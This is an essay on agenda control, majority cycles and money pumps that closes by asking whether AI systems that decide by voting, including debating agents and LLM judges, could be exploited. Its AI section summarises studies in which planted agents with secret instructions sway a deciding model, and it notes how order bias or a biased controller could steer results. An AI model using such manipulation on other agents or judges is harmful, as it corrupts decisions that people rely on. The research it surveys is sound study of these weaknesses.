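When the agenda is fixed in advance, members know what it is, but the setter can't react to their votes. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023), the published version of the work that supplied the four-option example, removes this restriction on the setter. In its model, the setter chooses each proposal after seeing the previous vote and can't commit to any later proposal. The voters know this, and they also know everyone's preferences and how many votes there will be.

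The setter in the example cannot make binding threats, but still gets w with three votes. The table gives the final outcome for each option in force and each number of votes left.

| Option in force | One vote left | Two votes left | Three votes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | y | x | w |
| y | x | w | w |
| x | w | w | w |
| w | w | w | w |

With one vote left, the setter proposes their favourite among the options that beat the one in force. They propose y if z is in force, x if y is in force, and w if x is in force. If w is already in force, the setter leaves it there.

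Now suppose z is in force with two votes left, and the setter proposes y. If y passes, the last vote will lead to x. If it fails, the last vote will lead to y. Members 1 and 2 prefer x to y, so they pass the proposal.

With three votes left, the setter again proposes y. If y passes, the outcome will be w, and if it fails, the outcome will be x. Members 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so they vote for y and it passes. The setter next proposes x, and the same two members pass it for the same reason. Finally, the setter proposes w, which beats x.

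These three proposals also worked on sincere voters, but now members 1 and 3 form the majority every time. Member 1 votes to replace z, their favourite, with y, their last choice. Member 3 then votes to replace y, their favourite, with x, their last choice. Both correctly foresee that each vote decides whether the final outcome is w or x, and both prefer w, even though all three members rank w below the default.

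Members 1 and 3 could keep z by voting down all three proposals, and both would be better off. But at the third vote, member 3 would rather join member 2 in passing y. Member 1 can foresee this, and so would join member 2 in passing the second proposal, to end up with x instead of y. Member 3 can foresee that too, and x is member 3's last choice, so member 3 settles for w at the first vote. Members 1 and 3 could keep z only if they had a way to bind themselves in advance.

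The setter's success depends on a condition that Ali and colleagues call *manipulability*. A choice is manipulable if, for every option other than the setter's favourite, there is another option that both the setter and a majority strictly prefer. The example qualifies because the setter strictly prefers y to z, x to y, and w to x, and a majority shares each of these preferences.

The main theorem covers an odd number of voters choosing from a finite list of options, with no one indifferent between any two. If the number of voting rounds is at least one less than the number of options, the setter gets their favourite from every default, in every equilibrium, if and only if the choice is manipulable. An equilibrium here is a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing their strategy at any point, and each member votes as if their vote were decisive.

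The proof extends the reasoning in the table. With one vote, the setter gets their favourite improvement on the default. With two, the members will get that improvement if they refuse the first proposal, so the setter can use the first proposal to get an improvement on it. Each additional vote allows one more improvement, until none remains.

If the choice isn't manipulable, the setter can get stuck. Suppose majorities instead prefer x to w, x to z and w to y, while y still beats z. Starting from z, the setter now gets x and can go no further. A setter who could commit to a fixed agenda would get w by announcing w first and y second, because the members would accept w to avoid y. Without commitment, the threat of y isn't credible, because the members know the setter would prefer to propose x if they rejected w.

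### Where the setter's power is complete

In the spatial model, almost every arrangement of ideal points is manipulable once there are at least three dimensions. Ali and colleagues prove this for Euclidean preferences when no four ideal points, including the setter's, lie in one plane. With more than three dimensions, this condition must hold for every choice of three dimensions. A setter who can hold enough votes can then get their own ideal point, or as close to it as they like. This is true even if the voters nearly agree with one another, the default is in the middle of their ideal points, and the setter's ideal point is far away. A fixed amendment agenda would barely move the outcome in that case, because the distance it can move the outcome shrinks to zero as the voters' ideal points come together.

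The proof relies on a small step that both the setter and a majority prefer. It starts with any option p and the plane through p at right angles to the line from p to the setter's ideal point. A short move within this plane barely hurts the setter. If the ideal point is 10 units away, a sideways move of 0.1 puts the option only 0.0005 farther from it. A majority will almost always favour some such move, because p can be unbeaten within the plane only if members' preferences balance very exactly. The setter can then tilt the move slightly, say 0.001 towards their ideal point. This more than makes up for the setter's loss, and if the tilt is small enough, the majority still gains.

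This argument can fail in two dimensions, where the only sideways moves are along a line and p may be the median position on that line. It does fail for some options whenever the setter's ideal point is outside the region enclosed by the voters' ideal points. Far-sighted members in the triangle example therefore have some protection that, by the theorem, they would not have in three dimensions. The setter can remove this protection by adding a third issue to the decision, even one already settled exactly as the setter wants.

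Transfers have a similar effect. If the group can combine a decision with payments, the choice is manipulable under any voting rule that gives no member a veto. With a simple majority, three votes are enough for the setter to get everything. The three-vote method for emptying a common fund therefore works on far-sighted members too. (When members are indifferent, this result assumes only that they always resolve the same tie the same way.)

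Requiring a larger majority mostly slows the setter down. If a proposal needs the support of q of the n members, the setter needs at most n/(n − q) rounds of voting, rounded up. For a group of nine, that is three rounds if proposals need five or six supporters, five rounds if they need seven, and nine rounds if they need eight.

### Why the deadline matters

Far-sighted members can sometimes do better if nobody knows which vote will be the last. In *Bargaining over an endogenous agenda*, Anesi and Seidmann (2014) model committees that keep amending the default until nobody can, or wants to, change it again. With a single setter, this model gives y as the outcome in the four-option example.

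If x were in force, the setter would propose w next and win. Everyone can see that accepting x therefore means accepting w. Once y is in force, members 2 and 3 refuse x because they prefer y to w. A known last vote would stop the setter at x, but without one the setter can't promise to stop there. The table shows how the number of votes changes the outcome when z is the default.

| Votes allowed | Final outcome | Members who prefer it to z |
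|---|---|---|
| One | y | 2 and 3 |
| Two | x | 2 |
| Three or more, with a known last vote | w | None |
| No limit | y | 2 and 3 |

Ali and colleagues prove that this pattern holds whenever the list of options is finite and preferences are strict. Extra votes before a known deadline never hurt the setter, but having no deadline never leaves the setter better off than a single vote would. A setter may therefore want to create a deadline, for instance by manufacturing a crisis or attaching the decision to something that can't wait.

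Diermeier and Fong (2011), in *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, also found that open-ended reconsideration limits the setter's power. Voters protect one another's benefits to preserve their own bargaining positions in later votes. Diermeier and Fong add that the setter would prefer to limit its own ability to reopen decisions.

Leaving the end open does not fully protect the members. Anesi and Seidmann give an example, with a different set-up, in which a winning coalition changes the default and leaves all of its own members worse off than when they started. For some groups, including the basic three-option cycle, the kind of equilibrium they study doesn't exist, so their model gives no prediction. An uncertain deadline protects the members only while it stays uncertain. When transfers are possible, three votes' notice of the end is enough for the setter to take everything. For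 an agent deciding how to spend a free hour, the start of the hour would be an obvious deadline.

### When only some members look ahead

In the four-option example, the setter gets w whether all the members are sincere or all of them look ahead. This doesn't show that the setter gets w when some members are sincere and others look ahead. Ali and colleagues leave this case open and suspect that the answer depends on the kind of partial foresight and on who has it.

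The example supports that suspicion. Suppose there are three votes, exactly one member looks ahead, and both that member and the setter know that the other two vote sincerely. If member 3 is the one who looks ahead, the group ends at y. Member 1 sincerely opposes any move away from z, so member 3's vote decides whether y passes. Member 3 rejects y at the first two votes, because accepting it early would lead to w, and accepts it at the last vote, when the setter can make no further proposals.

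If only member 2 looks ahead, the group ends at x by similar reasoning. If only member 1 looks ahead, the group still ends at w, because member 1 can't prevent members 2 and 3 from leaving z and prefers w to the other outcomes still reachable. So one far-sighted member can sometimes prevent an outcome that three can't. When all three look ahead, member 3 can no longer hold out for y, because member 1 would anticipate this and help pass an earlier proposal that leads to x.

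### Money pumps that work on one far-sighted person

*Money-Pump Arguments* reaches very similar conclusions about a single person with circular preferences. In the standard pump, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A starts with A and trades it for C, then C for B, then B for A minus a small fee. A person who knows all the offers in advance accepts C and pays nothing, because they refuse B, which would lead to A minus the fee, and they like that less than C. The far-sighted group facing the fixed agenda y, x, w also stops after one trade.

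Gustafsson then changes the pump so that the exploiter repeats any offer the person refuses, up to a total of three offers. The person will accept any third offer. Reasoning backward from there, the person sees that accepting the first offer leads to A minus the fee and refusing it leads to B. The person prefers the first outcome, so they accept all three trades and end up paying for A. Replacing A, C, B and A minus the fee with z, y, x and w gives exactly the three-vote example.

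Gustafsson is not fully satisfied with this version, because it relies on predictions about what the person would do after an irrational choice. Someone who has just chosen irrationally may have no good reason to trust their later choices. If they expected to keep making certain mistakes, refusing the first offer could be the rational thing to do.

The *upfront money pump* avoids this problem. The exploiter first offers A minus the fee in exchange for A. If the person refuses, the exploiter offers B, and then C if they refuse again. Accepting any offer ends the process. The person would take C over A at the last offer, so they would take B over C at the second. They therefore take A minus the fee over B at the first. They pay immediately, so the argument needs no assumption about how they would behave after an irrational choice. If small changes in money don't alter their preferences, a longer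 series of offers can make the first payment as large as the exploiter likes.

The same pump works on a group under the *successive procedure*, in which the first proposal to pass ends the voting. Suppose the setter announces w, then x, then y. If the group refuses w and x, y will beat z. If it refuses w, members 1 and 2 will therefore pass x to avoid y. Members 1 and 3 therefore accept w at the first vote, although all three members would choose z over w if w were the only proposal.

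Announcing the agenda therefore doesn't protect the group by itself. Shepsle and Weingast's result depends on each proposal facing the winner so far. Ali and colleagues note that under the successive procedure, a fixed agenda can reach any option at the end of a chain of majority preferences, however long. By McKelvey's theorem, such chains can lead almost anywhere, even in two dimensions. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987) similarly found that agendas have more influence over strategic voters when they can take any of the forms common in parliamentary practice, many of which Congress uses.

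The person and the group lose for different reasons. Gustafsson accepts that the person in the upfront pump is rational not to keep A, since they can't make their future self refuse B and C. He places the fault in the circular preferences that make those refusals impossible. The group's members can't count on later refusals because different majorities would form. Each member's own preferences are consistent, so Gustafsson's argument doesn't identify a fault in any of them.

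Each member must also know how the others rank the options and trust them to look ahead too, whereas the person has to predict only their own choices. The parts of a single agent might know one another better than legislators do, but this wouldn't help them in the example, where members 1 and 3 accept w because their predictions are accurate.

Gustafsson also takes the series of offers as given, whereas Ali and colleagues require the setter to want to make each proposal when the time comes. An exploiter who cares only about money has no reason to offer B for free after the person has refused to pay, so the threat behind the upfront pump might not be credible. Charging a little at every stage solves this problem. If y costs the group one cent, x two cents and w three, a setter who cares only about money ranks the options w, x, y, z, as in the example, and has a reason to make every offer.

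## Whether consistency is required of the whole or only of its members

By Gustafsson's argument, if anything in the four-option example is irrational, it is the group and not its members. Writers on artificial agents have often argued more broadly that any agent with inconsistent preferences can be led into losses it could have avoided. They conclude that an agent capable enough to avoid such losses will have consistent preferences, whatever it is made of. If they are right, a composite agent that decides by majority vote is either defective or developing into an agent with consistent preferences.

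### What the theorems prove

People who make this argument often appeal to "coherence theorems". The best-known candidate is a theorem about gambles that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. They proved that an agent's preferences meet four conditions if and only if we can give each outcome a number, its *utility*, so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher *expected utility*. A gamble's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Two of the conditions are completeness and transitivity, and the other two concern mixtures of gambles.

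- Independence: an agent that prefers gamble X to gamble Y also prefers a chance p of X, and otherwise Z, to the same chance p of Y, and otherwise Z.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse than Y.

Majority preference in the four-option example can't come from utilities. Option y would need a higher utility than z, x a higher one than y, w than x, and z than w, so z would need a higher utility than itself. But the theorem establishes only that two descriptions of an agent's preferences are equivalent. It doesn't deal with trades, fees or losses, or with what happens to an agent that fits neither description. The same is true of Leonard Savage's later theorem, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences.

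Some theorems do concern losses, but they don't show that preferences must be consistent. The Dutch book theorem shows that a bookmaker can offer someone bets that guarantee them a loss if and only if their degrees of belief break the laws of probability. This restricts beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem comes closer. It shows that a policy maximises expected utility, for some assignment of positive probabilities to the circumstances, if and only if no other policy does better in some circumstances and at least as well in all the rest. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. In 2007, Steve Omohundro tried to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's result from an absence of vulnerabilities, but he overlooked completeness and treated preferences without cycles as if they had to form a full ranking.

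The link between inconsistency and loss therefore has to come from money-pump arguments. These need premises about which offers an agent receives and how it responds, and the five premises for groups set out earlier could all be false of a particular agent. Gustafsson's pump against circular preferences also assumes that preferences are complete, which holds in the four-option example because three members with strict rankings can't tie.

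Gustafsson argues about what rationality requires, not about what agents will be like. Someone who expects capable agents to become consistent must also assume that something, such as competition or a designer, will correct or eliminate agents that lose resources. An agent that nobody tries to exploit could keep its cyclic preferences indefinitely.

For majority cycles, though, the argument is almost as strong if it is not called a theorem, because the agent strictly prefers every trade in the cycle and so its own preferences lead it all the way round. The criticism is much more damaging to the claim that agents must have complete preferences, as the case of members with vetoes will show.

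### Can a group be irrational?

Arrow first required group preferences to form a ranking because, he argued, group choice should reflect rational choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Buchanan criticised this in *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets* (1954) for transferring properties of individual choice to collective choice.

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock developed the point in *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent*. They presume that only individuals choose. A group decision results when a rule combines the members' separate choices, and they see no reason to expect a series of such decisions to be orderly. They also do not think it desirable to change the rules to make the decisions orderly.

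In May's marriage experiment, the class as a whole had the same cycle as 17 of its students. On Buchanan and Tullock's view, the class made no mistake, because it didn't choose anything. One might even welcome cycles in a society, because they mean that any majority can be replaced by another. The 17 students, however, violated Buchanan and Tullock's assumption that individuals have transitive preferences. Buchanan and Tullock make this assumption because they could not otherwise explain the order we observe in economic and political life.

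But their argument may not apply to composite agents. Buchanan and Tullock find it hard to see why group decisions should serve any particular goal unless one accepts an "organic conception" of the group, which they reject for societies. That conception fits a composite agent much better. The desires to eat, sleep and play don't exist apart from the person who has them, and most of us would say that the person chooses how to spend the free hour. If so, the person looks more like one of May's students than like the class, though a composite agent made of independent firms or people looks more like the class.

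Choices alone can't settle whether consistency is required of the whole or only of its members. Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. Suppose someone swaps a Thai meal for an Italian one on Monday, Italian for Indian on Tuesday, and Indian for Thai on Wednesday. The swaps look circular but make sense if the person wants variety. By the same reasoning, a composite agent's cycle is a failure only relative to some aim, and it may be unclear whether the agent has any aims apart from those of its members.

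The main formal result of Sen's paper, however, extends Arrow's theorem without requiring group choice to be internally consistent at all. Someone who agrees with Buchanan that groups needn't be rational therefore still faces a version of Arrow's problem.

### Groups that have to give reasons

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents in their own right and have to keep their judgments consistent. The standard illustration is a court of three judges. A defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

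| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority's three answers contradict one another. The court can't publish all three as its judgment, because the losing party would ask how they fit together. It could vote only on the first two questions and let the answers determine the verdict, but it would find the defendant liable even though two of its three judges disagree. According to List and Pettit, a group that acts on its judgments and makes commitments to others will sometimes have to accept such results.

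This is a good answer to Buchanan for courts, and probably for companies and governments that have to explain themselves. It applies less clearly to a majority cycle among preferences. A group that moves from z to y to x to w contradicts itself only if it also claims that each choice was the best available. Plott and Levine's flying club, for example, could buy aircraft without publicly stating which ones were best. So whether a composite agent needs consistency for this reason depends on its dealings with others, such as whether they rely on its promises or explanations.

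### Arrow's reply

In the 1963 second edition of his book, Arrow replaced his original reason for wanting a ranking with the argument that transitivity makes the group's choice independent of the path taken to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow didn't develop this idea, but Plott did in 1973.

Plott imagined a group that divides its options into smaller sets, chooses from each set, and then chooses again among the winners. The procedure is *path independent* if the final choice doesn't depend on how the group divided the options. Majority voting fails this test in the three-option cycle, where a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. If the group starts with the sets {a, b} and {b, c}, the winners are a and b, and a wins the final vote. If it starts with {a, c} and {b, c}, the winners are c and b, and b wins.

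Arrow's new reason is more persuasive than the old one because it holds even if Buchanan is right that groups have no preferences of their own. When the result depends on the division, whoever makes the division can decide the result, and the members have grounds to object to that.

Plott's analysis shows, though, that path independence doesn't require the fully transitive group preferences Arrow asked for. It is enough that the group's preferences are complete and its strict preferences are transitive, even if its indifference is not. Sen had already found in 1969 that a rule can meet this weaker requirement along with all of Arrow's other conditions.

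Allan Gibbard then showed that every such rule creates what he called a liberum veto oligarchy. Some set of members, the oligarchs, can impose any strict preference they all share, and each of them can block any strict preference they oppose. An oligarchy of one is a dictatorship. The encyclopedia describes such rules as an unpromising way out of Arrow's theorem. But an oligarchy can include every member, in which case the rule is unanimous consent.

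### What vetoes do to the cycle

The table shows how the four-option example changes if a proposal needs the consent of all three members.

| Proposed change | Majority rule | Unanimous consent |
|---|---|---|
| z to y | Passes | Member 1 vetoes |
| y to x | Passes | Member 3 vetoes |
| x to w | Passes | Member 2 vetoes |
| w to z | Passes | Passes |

Each step from z to w made one member worse off, and that member can now block it. The only change that all three support is from w to z, which undoes the damage. Reordering the proposals doesn't help the agenda setter, because all three would refuse to replace z with w, and each of the other changes has at least one opponent.

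More generally, a change passes under this rule only if every member prefers it. Each change leaves all the members better off, so the group can't return to an earlier option or pay to go round in a circle. The vetoes provide this protection. Having subagents isn't enough, since the same three members have a cycle under majority rule.

The rule is path independent in Plott's sense. However the group divides the four options, it rejects w and keeps x, y and z. But it can't choose among those three, so if one of them is the default, that option stays. An outsider who could set the default could still decide which of the three the group ends up with.

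### Gaps in preferences

Under unanimous consent, the group has a *gap* in its preferences between z and y. It is not indifferent between them, because an indifferent group should switch from z to y if a dollar were added to y, and from y to z if a dollar were added to z. Member 1, who ranks z first and y last, would still veto the first switch, and members 2 and 3 would still refuse the second. The group's preferences are therefore incomplete, so Gustafsson's assumption of completeness fails for this group.

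*Why Not Subagents?* starts from an argument in the opposite direction. For any agent with a finite list of options and transitive strict preferences, even preferences with gaps, there is a committee whose unanimous preferences are exactly the same. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a related result for gambles in 2004. They dropped completeness from conditions like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and showed that the agent then prefers one gamble to another when all the utility functions in a set agree.

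In the four-option example, a committee of two members, one ranking the options x, y, z, w and the other z, w, y, x, would behave just like the committee of three. The two members agree only that z is better than w. Someone who saw only the group's choices couldn't tell whether they came from two members, three members, or a single agent that had never made up its mind about most of the options.

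Gaps can still harm an agent that doesn't keep the default when it has no preference. Suppose an agent with these preferences tosses a coin whenever it neither prefers nor disprefers a swap. An exploiter offers it x for z and then w for x. One time in four, the agent accepts both offers and ends up with w, although it prefers z. It accepts these swaps by chance, whereas in the majority cycle the agent accepts each swap because it prefers it.

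The agent can protect itself by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. For example, after giving up z for x, it refuses w, which is worse than z. This policy never forces the agent to act against a preference if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows all the offers in advance, and it can predict its own later choices.

Suppose the agent gives up A and later faces a choice between B and C. The policy rules out B because the agent prefers A to B, so the agent has to take C. If it preferred B to C, it would also prefer A to C by transitivity, and both later options would be worse than A. An agent with foresight wouldn't have given up A for that choice.

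The proof fails for majority preference. Let A be z, B be x and C be y. A majority prefers y to z, so it makes sense to give up z. A majority also prefers z to x, so the policy rules out x and leaves y, even though a majority prefers x to y. An agent with a majority cycle can therefore follow this policy only by sometimes refusing what it prefers, whereas an agent with gaps never has to. This makes money pumps a much weaker argument against gaps than against cycles.

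Defenders of complete preferences reply that an agent with incomplete preferences passes up guaranteed gains, even if it avoids guaranteed losses. Suppose the agent plans to eat, its hungry and tired parts each have a veto, and each would give up several dollars to get its way. Someone offers the agent $1 to switch to sleeping, and will then offer another $1 to switch back. If it accepted both offers, it would eat as planned and have $2 more, which both parts prefer. But once the agent has agreed to sleep, the tired part will veto the switch back. The hungry part foresees this and vetoes the first offer, so the agent misses out on the $2.

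An agent with a single consistent ranking and the same foresight would accept both offers, or stop after the first because it liked sleeping plus $1 more. Missing out on this is a disadvantage of gaps, and a later section considers contracts that would let the parts accept both offers. But it differs from being drained of resources, because an exploiter profits from a money pump and so has a reason to look for agents with cycles, whereas in this example someone has to give money away.

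### Whose loss is it?

An intermediate position lies between requiring consistency of every agent and denying that groups need it. On this view, a group's vulnerability to exploitation gives its members a reason to care about its consistency only if the members bear the losses.

*A Dutch Book for Group Decision-Making?* (Rabinowicz and Bovens, 2009) makes a similar distinction. Three players each get a black or white hat at random in the dark. The chance that the hats are not all the same colour is 3/4, so a player might pay a bookmaker $3 for a bet that pays $4 if they differ. When the lights go on, each player sees the other two hats but not their own. At least one player must see two hats of the same colour, and for that player the chance falls to 1/2. If this player sells the bookmaker the same bet for $2, the group is certain to lose $1.

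Rabinowicz and Bovens consider the loss "not too worrisome" if each player cares only about their own winnings. As in a prisoner's dilemma, people who each pursue their own advantage can do badly as a group. But if the players are all trying to maximise the group's winnings, the loss would indicate a breakdown in the group's rationality.

Neither kind of player should offer to sell the bet. Suppose every player who sees matching hats offers, and the bookmaker picks one of them at random. If the hats differ, only one player offers, and that player loses $2. If the hats are all the same, all three offer, and each has a one-in-three chance of winning $2. A self-interested player who sees matching hats therefore loses about 67 cents on average by offering. A player acting for the group should not offer either, because the others will sell the bet anyway when it is a good one. The difference between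 the two kinds of player still matters for majority cycles, where the losses are harder to avoid.

When a setter leads the group from z to w, every member loses. This gives every member a reason to want a different voting rule, but not a reason to vote differently under the existing one. In the three-vote version with a known deadline, members 1 and 3 knew where the votes were leading and still did best by accepting w.

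If the setter stops at y, only member 1 has a reason to complain. That complaint isn't really about inconsistency, since a group that always followed member 3's ranking would be consistent and would also choose y.

The hardest case for the middle position is one where the whole loses but none of its members do. This happened to the computer buyer who followed the majority of consumer publications. The buyer had a reason to care about the cycle, though the publications did not. But the buyer was a separate person from the publications. If a composite agent is nothing more than its subagents, and none of them minds losing the money, it is hard to say who has been harmed.

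This situation may not last in a long-lived agent. Money wasted today can't buy food tomorrow or pay for a quiet place to sleep, so the hungry and tired parts eventually lose as well. Whether this gives them a reason to care now depends on how far ahead their preferences reach, since a part that wants only to sleep tonight doesn't care whether the agent can pay next month's rent.

The middle position leaves out outsiders, who can also have a stake. A landlord who has signed a lease with such an agent has a reason to want its decisions to stay fixed, even if none of the agent's parts minds paying to change them.

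## Whether AI systems that vote can be exploited this way

Developers already build AI systems that decide by voting. Some sample many answers from one language model and return the most common one. Others let several models discuss a question before they vote, or ask models which of two outputs is better. Most of these systems lack at least one of the conditions for a money pump. A committee of AI agents that voted repeatedly on how to spend a budget could meet all of them, but nobody appears to have tested whether an agenda setter could exploit such a committee.

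### What an exploitable system needs

To lead a system of sincere voters round a majority cycle, an agenda setter needs five conditions.

- The system's parts have different preferences, which stay the same from one vote to the next.
- There are at least three options.
- The system decides repeatedly, each time by majority vote between two options.
- The winner of one vote is the default in the next.
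- An outsider, or one of the parts, controls which options come up and when voting ends.

Even a system that meets all five conditions may be safe, because different preferences don't always form a cycle. To be exploited, the system must also control something worth taking, such as money or computing time. Every system in the table can face three or more options, so the table covers only the other four conditions.

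| System | Different, stable preferences | Repeated pairwise votes | Result carries over | Someone controls the options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote over sampled answers | No | No | No | Rarely |
| Agents that discuss and then vote | Sometimes | Rarely | In some designs | Sometimes |
| Model judges comparing pairs of outputs | Partly | Yes | Only in knockouts | Often |
| Standing committee with a budget | Yes, if the agents have different goals | Depends on its rules | Yes | Probably |

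### One vote on a factual answer

In *self-consistency*, a common method, a model works through the same question many times, and the system returns the most frequent answer. This is a *plurality* vote, which an answer can win without a majority. Suppose nine attempts at a maths problem give 12 five times, 15 three times and 20 once. The system returns 12 and stops. It doesn't hold one vote between 12 and 15 and then another between the winner and 20, so nobody can control the order of votes. No attempt is worse off when the system returns a different answer. Because there is no later vote, nobody can charge the system to change its answer and then charge it again to change back.

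Even the order in which a system polls its voters doesn't have to affect the result. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *EMS*, polled nine different models and stopped as soon as the leading answer was certain to win. This happens when its lead over the runner-up is greater than the number of models still to vote. If the first five models agree, for example, the other four can't change the result. Across five sets of test questions, the method used an average of 5.84 models per question instead of nine, with the same average accuracy of 87%.

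Control over the list of answers can still change which one wins. *Compare to Correct* (Hua, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with seven rankings of three answers. Three rank A over B over C, two rank B over C over A, and two rank C over B over A. A wins the plurality vote with three first places, although head to head B beats A by four to three and C by five to two. Removing C from the list would make B the winner. B is the Condorcet winner, so there is no cycle, and the removal changes the result only once.

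Sampled answers don't come with full rankings, so Hua and colleagues compared the model's confidence in its attempts. They looked at questions where the vote chose a wrong answer although at least one attempt was right. In 70% to 92% of these cases, depending on the model and the test, the model's confidence tended to be higher for attempts that reached a correct answer than for attempts that reached a wrong answer with at least as many votes. Counting votes therefore discards useful information, but these results don't show that the attempts have preferences, let alone cyclic ones.

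### Agents that discuss before they vote

*Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) found that most systems in which models discuss a problem decide by majority vote, by consensus or by having one model judge. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) compared these three methods using Llama 3 models. Consensus worked better on knowledge questions, while voting and judging worked better on logic questions. Such comparisons measure accuracy on questions with known answers. The agents have no conflicting interests, so we can't infer from the results what would happen if they did.

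Some designs carry results over from one vote to the next. In *RoundTable* (2024), a winning proposal replaces the group's current result, which stands as the default if no proposal passes. But the agents make the proposals themselves and vote on all of them together, so no single agenda setter can choose a sequence of pairwise votes.

Other designs give one part power over the procedure. In *Consilience* (2026), a controller model receives each agent's current beliefs and decides whether to continue the discussion or call the final vote. It can't add or remove answers, but a controller biased towards one answer could wait until that answer was ahead and then call the vote, which would be a form of agenda control that doesn't require a cycle.

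Tillmann also notes that almost all these systems stop after a fixed number of rounds to avoid endless discussion. If the rounds were votes and the agents knew the limit, this deadline could help an agenda setter.

Agents that discuss a question can also copy one another's mistakes. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026), one agent made a decision after reading the opinions of five others. Some or all of these five had secret instructions to argue for a particular wrong answer. Most models coped with one or two such agents, but their accuracy fell sharply when there were three. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, was right less than 10% of the time when all five argued for the wrong answer.

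An attacker who uses this weakness changes what the deciding agent believes, while an agenda setter can exploit a majority cycle without changing anyone's mind. One way to tell the two apart would be to have the agents vote without seeing one another's answers, because that would prevent copying but wouldn't remove a majority cycle.

### Model judges and the order of options

Developers often use a language model as a judge to pick the better of two outputs. A single judge may pick A over B, B over C and C over A, but this isn't a majority cycle because there is only one voter. The choices may not reflect a preference either, since many judges favour whichever output comes first.

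In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by asking six models to compare pairs of graphic designs in both orders. Depending on the model, 44% to 87% of pairs led it to choose the same position both times, and therefore a different design. Someone who controlled the order could decide many of these comparisons even without a cycle. The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and count contradictory answers as a tie.

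The order in which responses are shown explains much of the inconsistency in judges' choices, but not all of it. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked two older models to compare responses to the same instructions, averaging over both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's choices among three responses were inconsistent for 4% to 8% of instructions, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's for 21% to 23%. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, order affected at least one of the three comparisons for more than 96% of instructions. But GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes inconsistent even when order didn't affect any of its choices.

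Cycle rates for other judges vary widely. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested judges on long answers to questions and found cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. On average, 0.8% to 4.1% of the sets of three summaries formed a cycle. But each document had 56 such sets, and 33% to 67% of documents had at least one cycle, depending on the judge and the quality it was judging. A setter who can choose which summaries to compare may need only one cycle to exploit the judge.

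Most of these cycles probably involve outputs of similar quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) reports that order effects and inconsistent choices are concentrated in close comparisons, and an earlier study traced 85% to 90% of inconsistencies to ties. Going round such a cycle once would do little harm, but an agenda setter with many similar outputs might be able to move the group's choice from a good output to a bad one in small steps.

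Judges on a panel may not vote independently. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a majority vote of nine models was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% predicted for independent voters. Judges that think alike are less likely to have the opposing rankings that create a majority cycle. However, if they all share the same inconsistency, the panel will have it too.

How much power an organiser has depends on which outputs the judges compare.

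- In a *round robin*, the judges compare every pair. The translation system in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) does this in both orders and scores each translation by its wins minus its losses. With a fixed list of translations, there is no order of votes to exploit.
- In a *knockout*, the winner of each comparison faces the next output. If three outputs form a cycle, the organiser can pick the winner, as in the three-option example.
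- In a *baseline* comparison, the judges compare every output with the same opponent. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models using each of them in turn as the baseline, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. Whoever chooses the baseline can therefore influence the ranking, even though Xu and colleagues found no cycles in the models' average win rates.

None of these is a money pump, because each procedure ends with a ranking or a winner and the judges have nothing to pay with. An organiser could still use a knockout or a baseline to favour a particular model.

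### Cycles in human preference data

Developers also train models on people's choices between responses. A *reward model* turns these choices into a score for each response, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring responses. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if there are no ties, scores can match every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle.

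They then prove that if at least three raters rank n responses under impartial culture, with every ranking equally likely, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% exponentially fast as n grows. This chance is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

The result also holds in the *Luce model*, where some responses tend to rank higher than others. Each response has a weight. A rater picks the first-place response at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, then fills each later place in the same way from the responses that remain. The weights must stay between two fixed positive limits, however many responses there are, and the constants now depend on those limits and on the number of raters.

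These assumptions limit how far the theorem applies to real data. In the Luce model, a response with weight 2 ranks above one with weight 1 two times in three. So if all the weights differ, the population's majority preferences follow the weights and contain no cycle. Cycles appear because a few randomly chosen raters rank many responses, some with nearly equal weights. If the list of responses is fixed and their weights differ, cycles become rare as the number of raters grows, which also happens in large electorates.

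The theorem also doesn't give a figure for a particular number of responses. For three responses, Liu, Long and colleagues ran a simulation in which every way of dividing a population among the six possible rankings was equally likely. About 6% of the simulated populations had a cycle. Even when there is a cycle, one response may still beat every other in a head-to-head vote. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth is the Condorcet winner.

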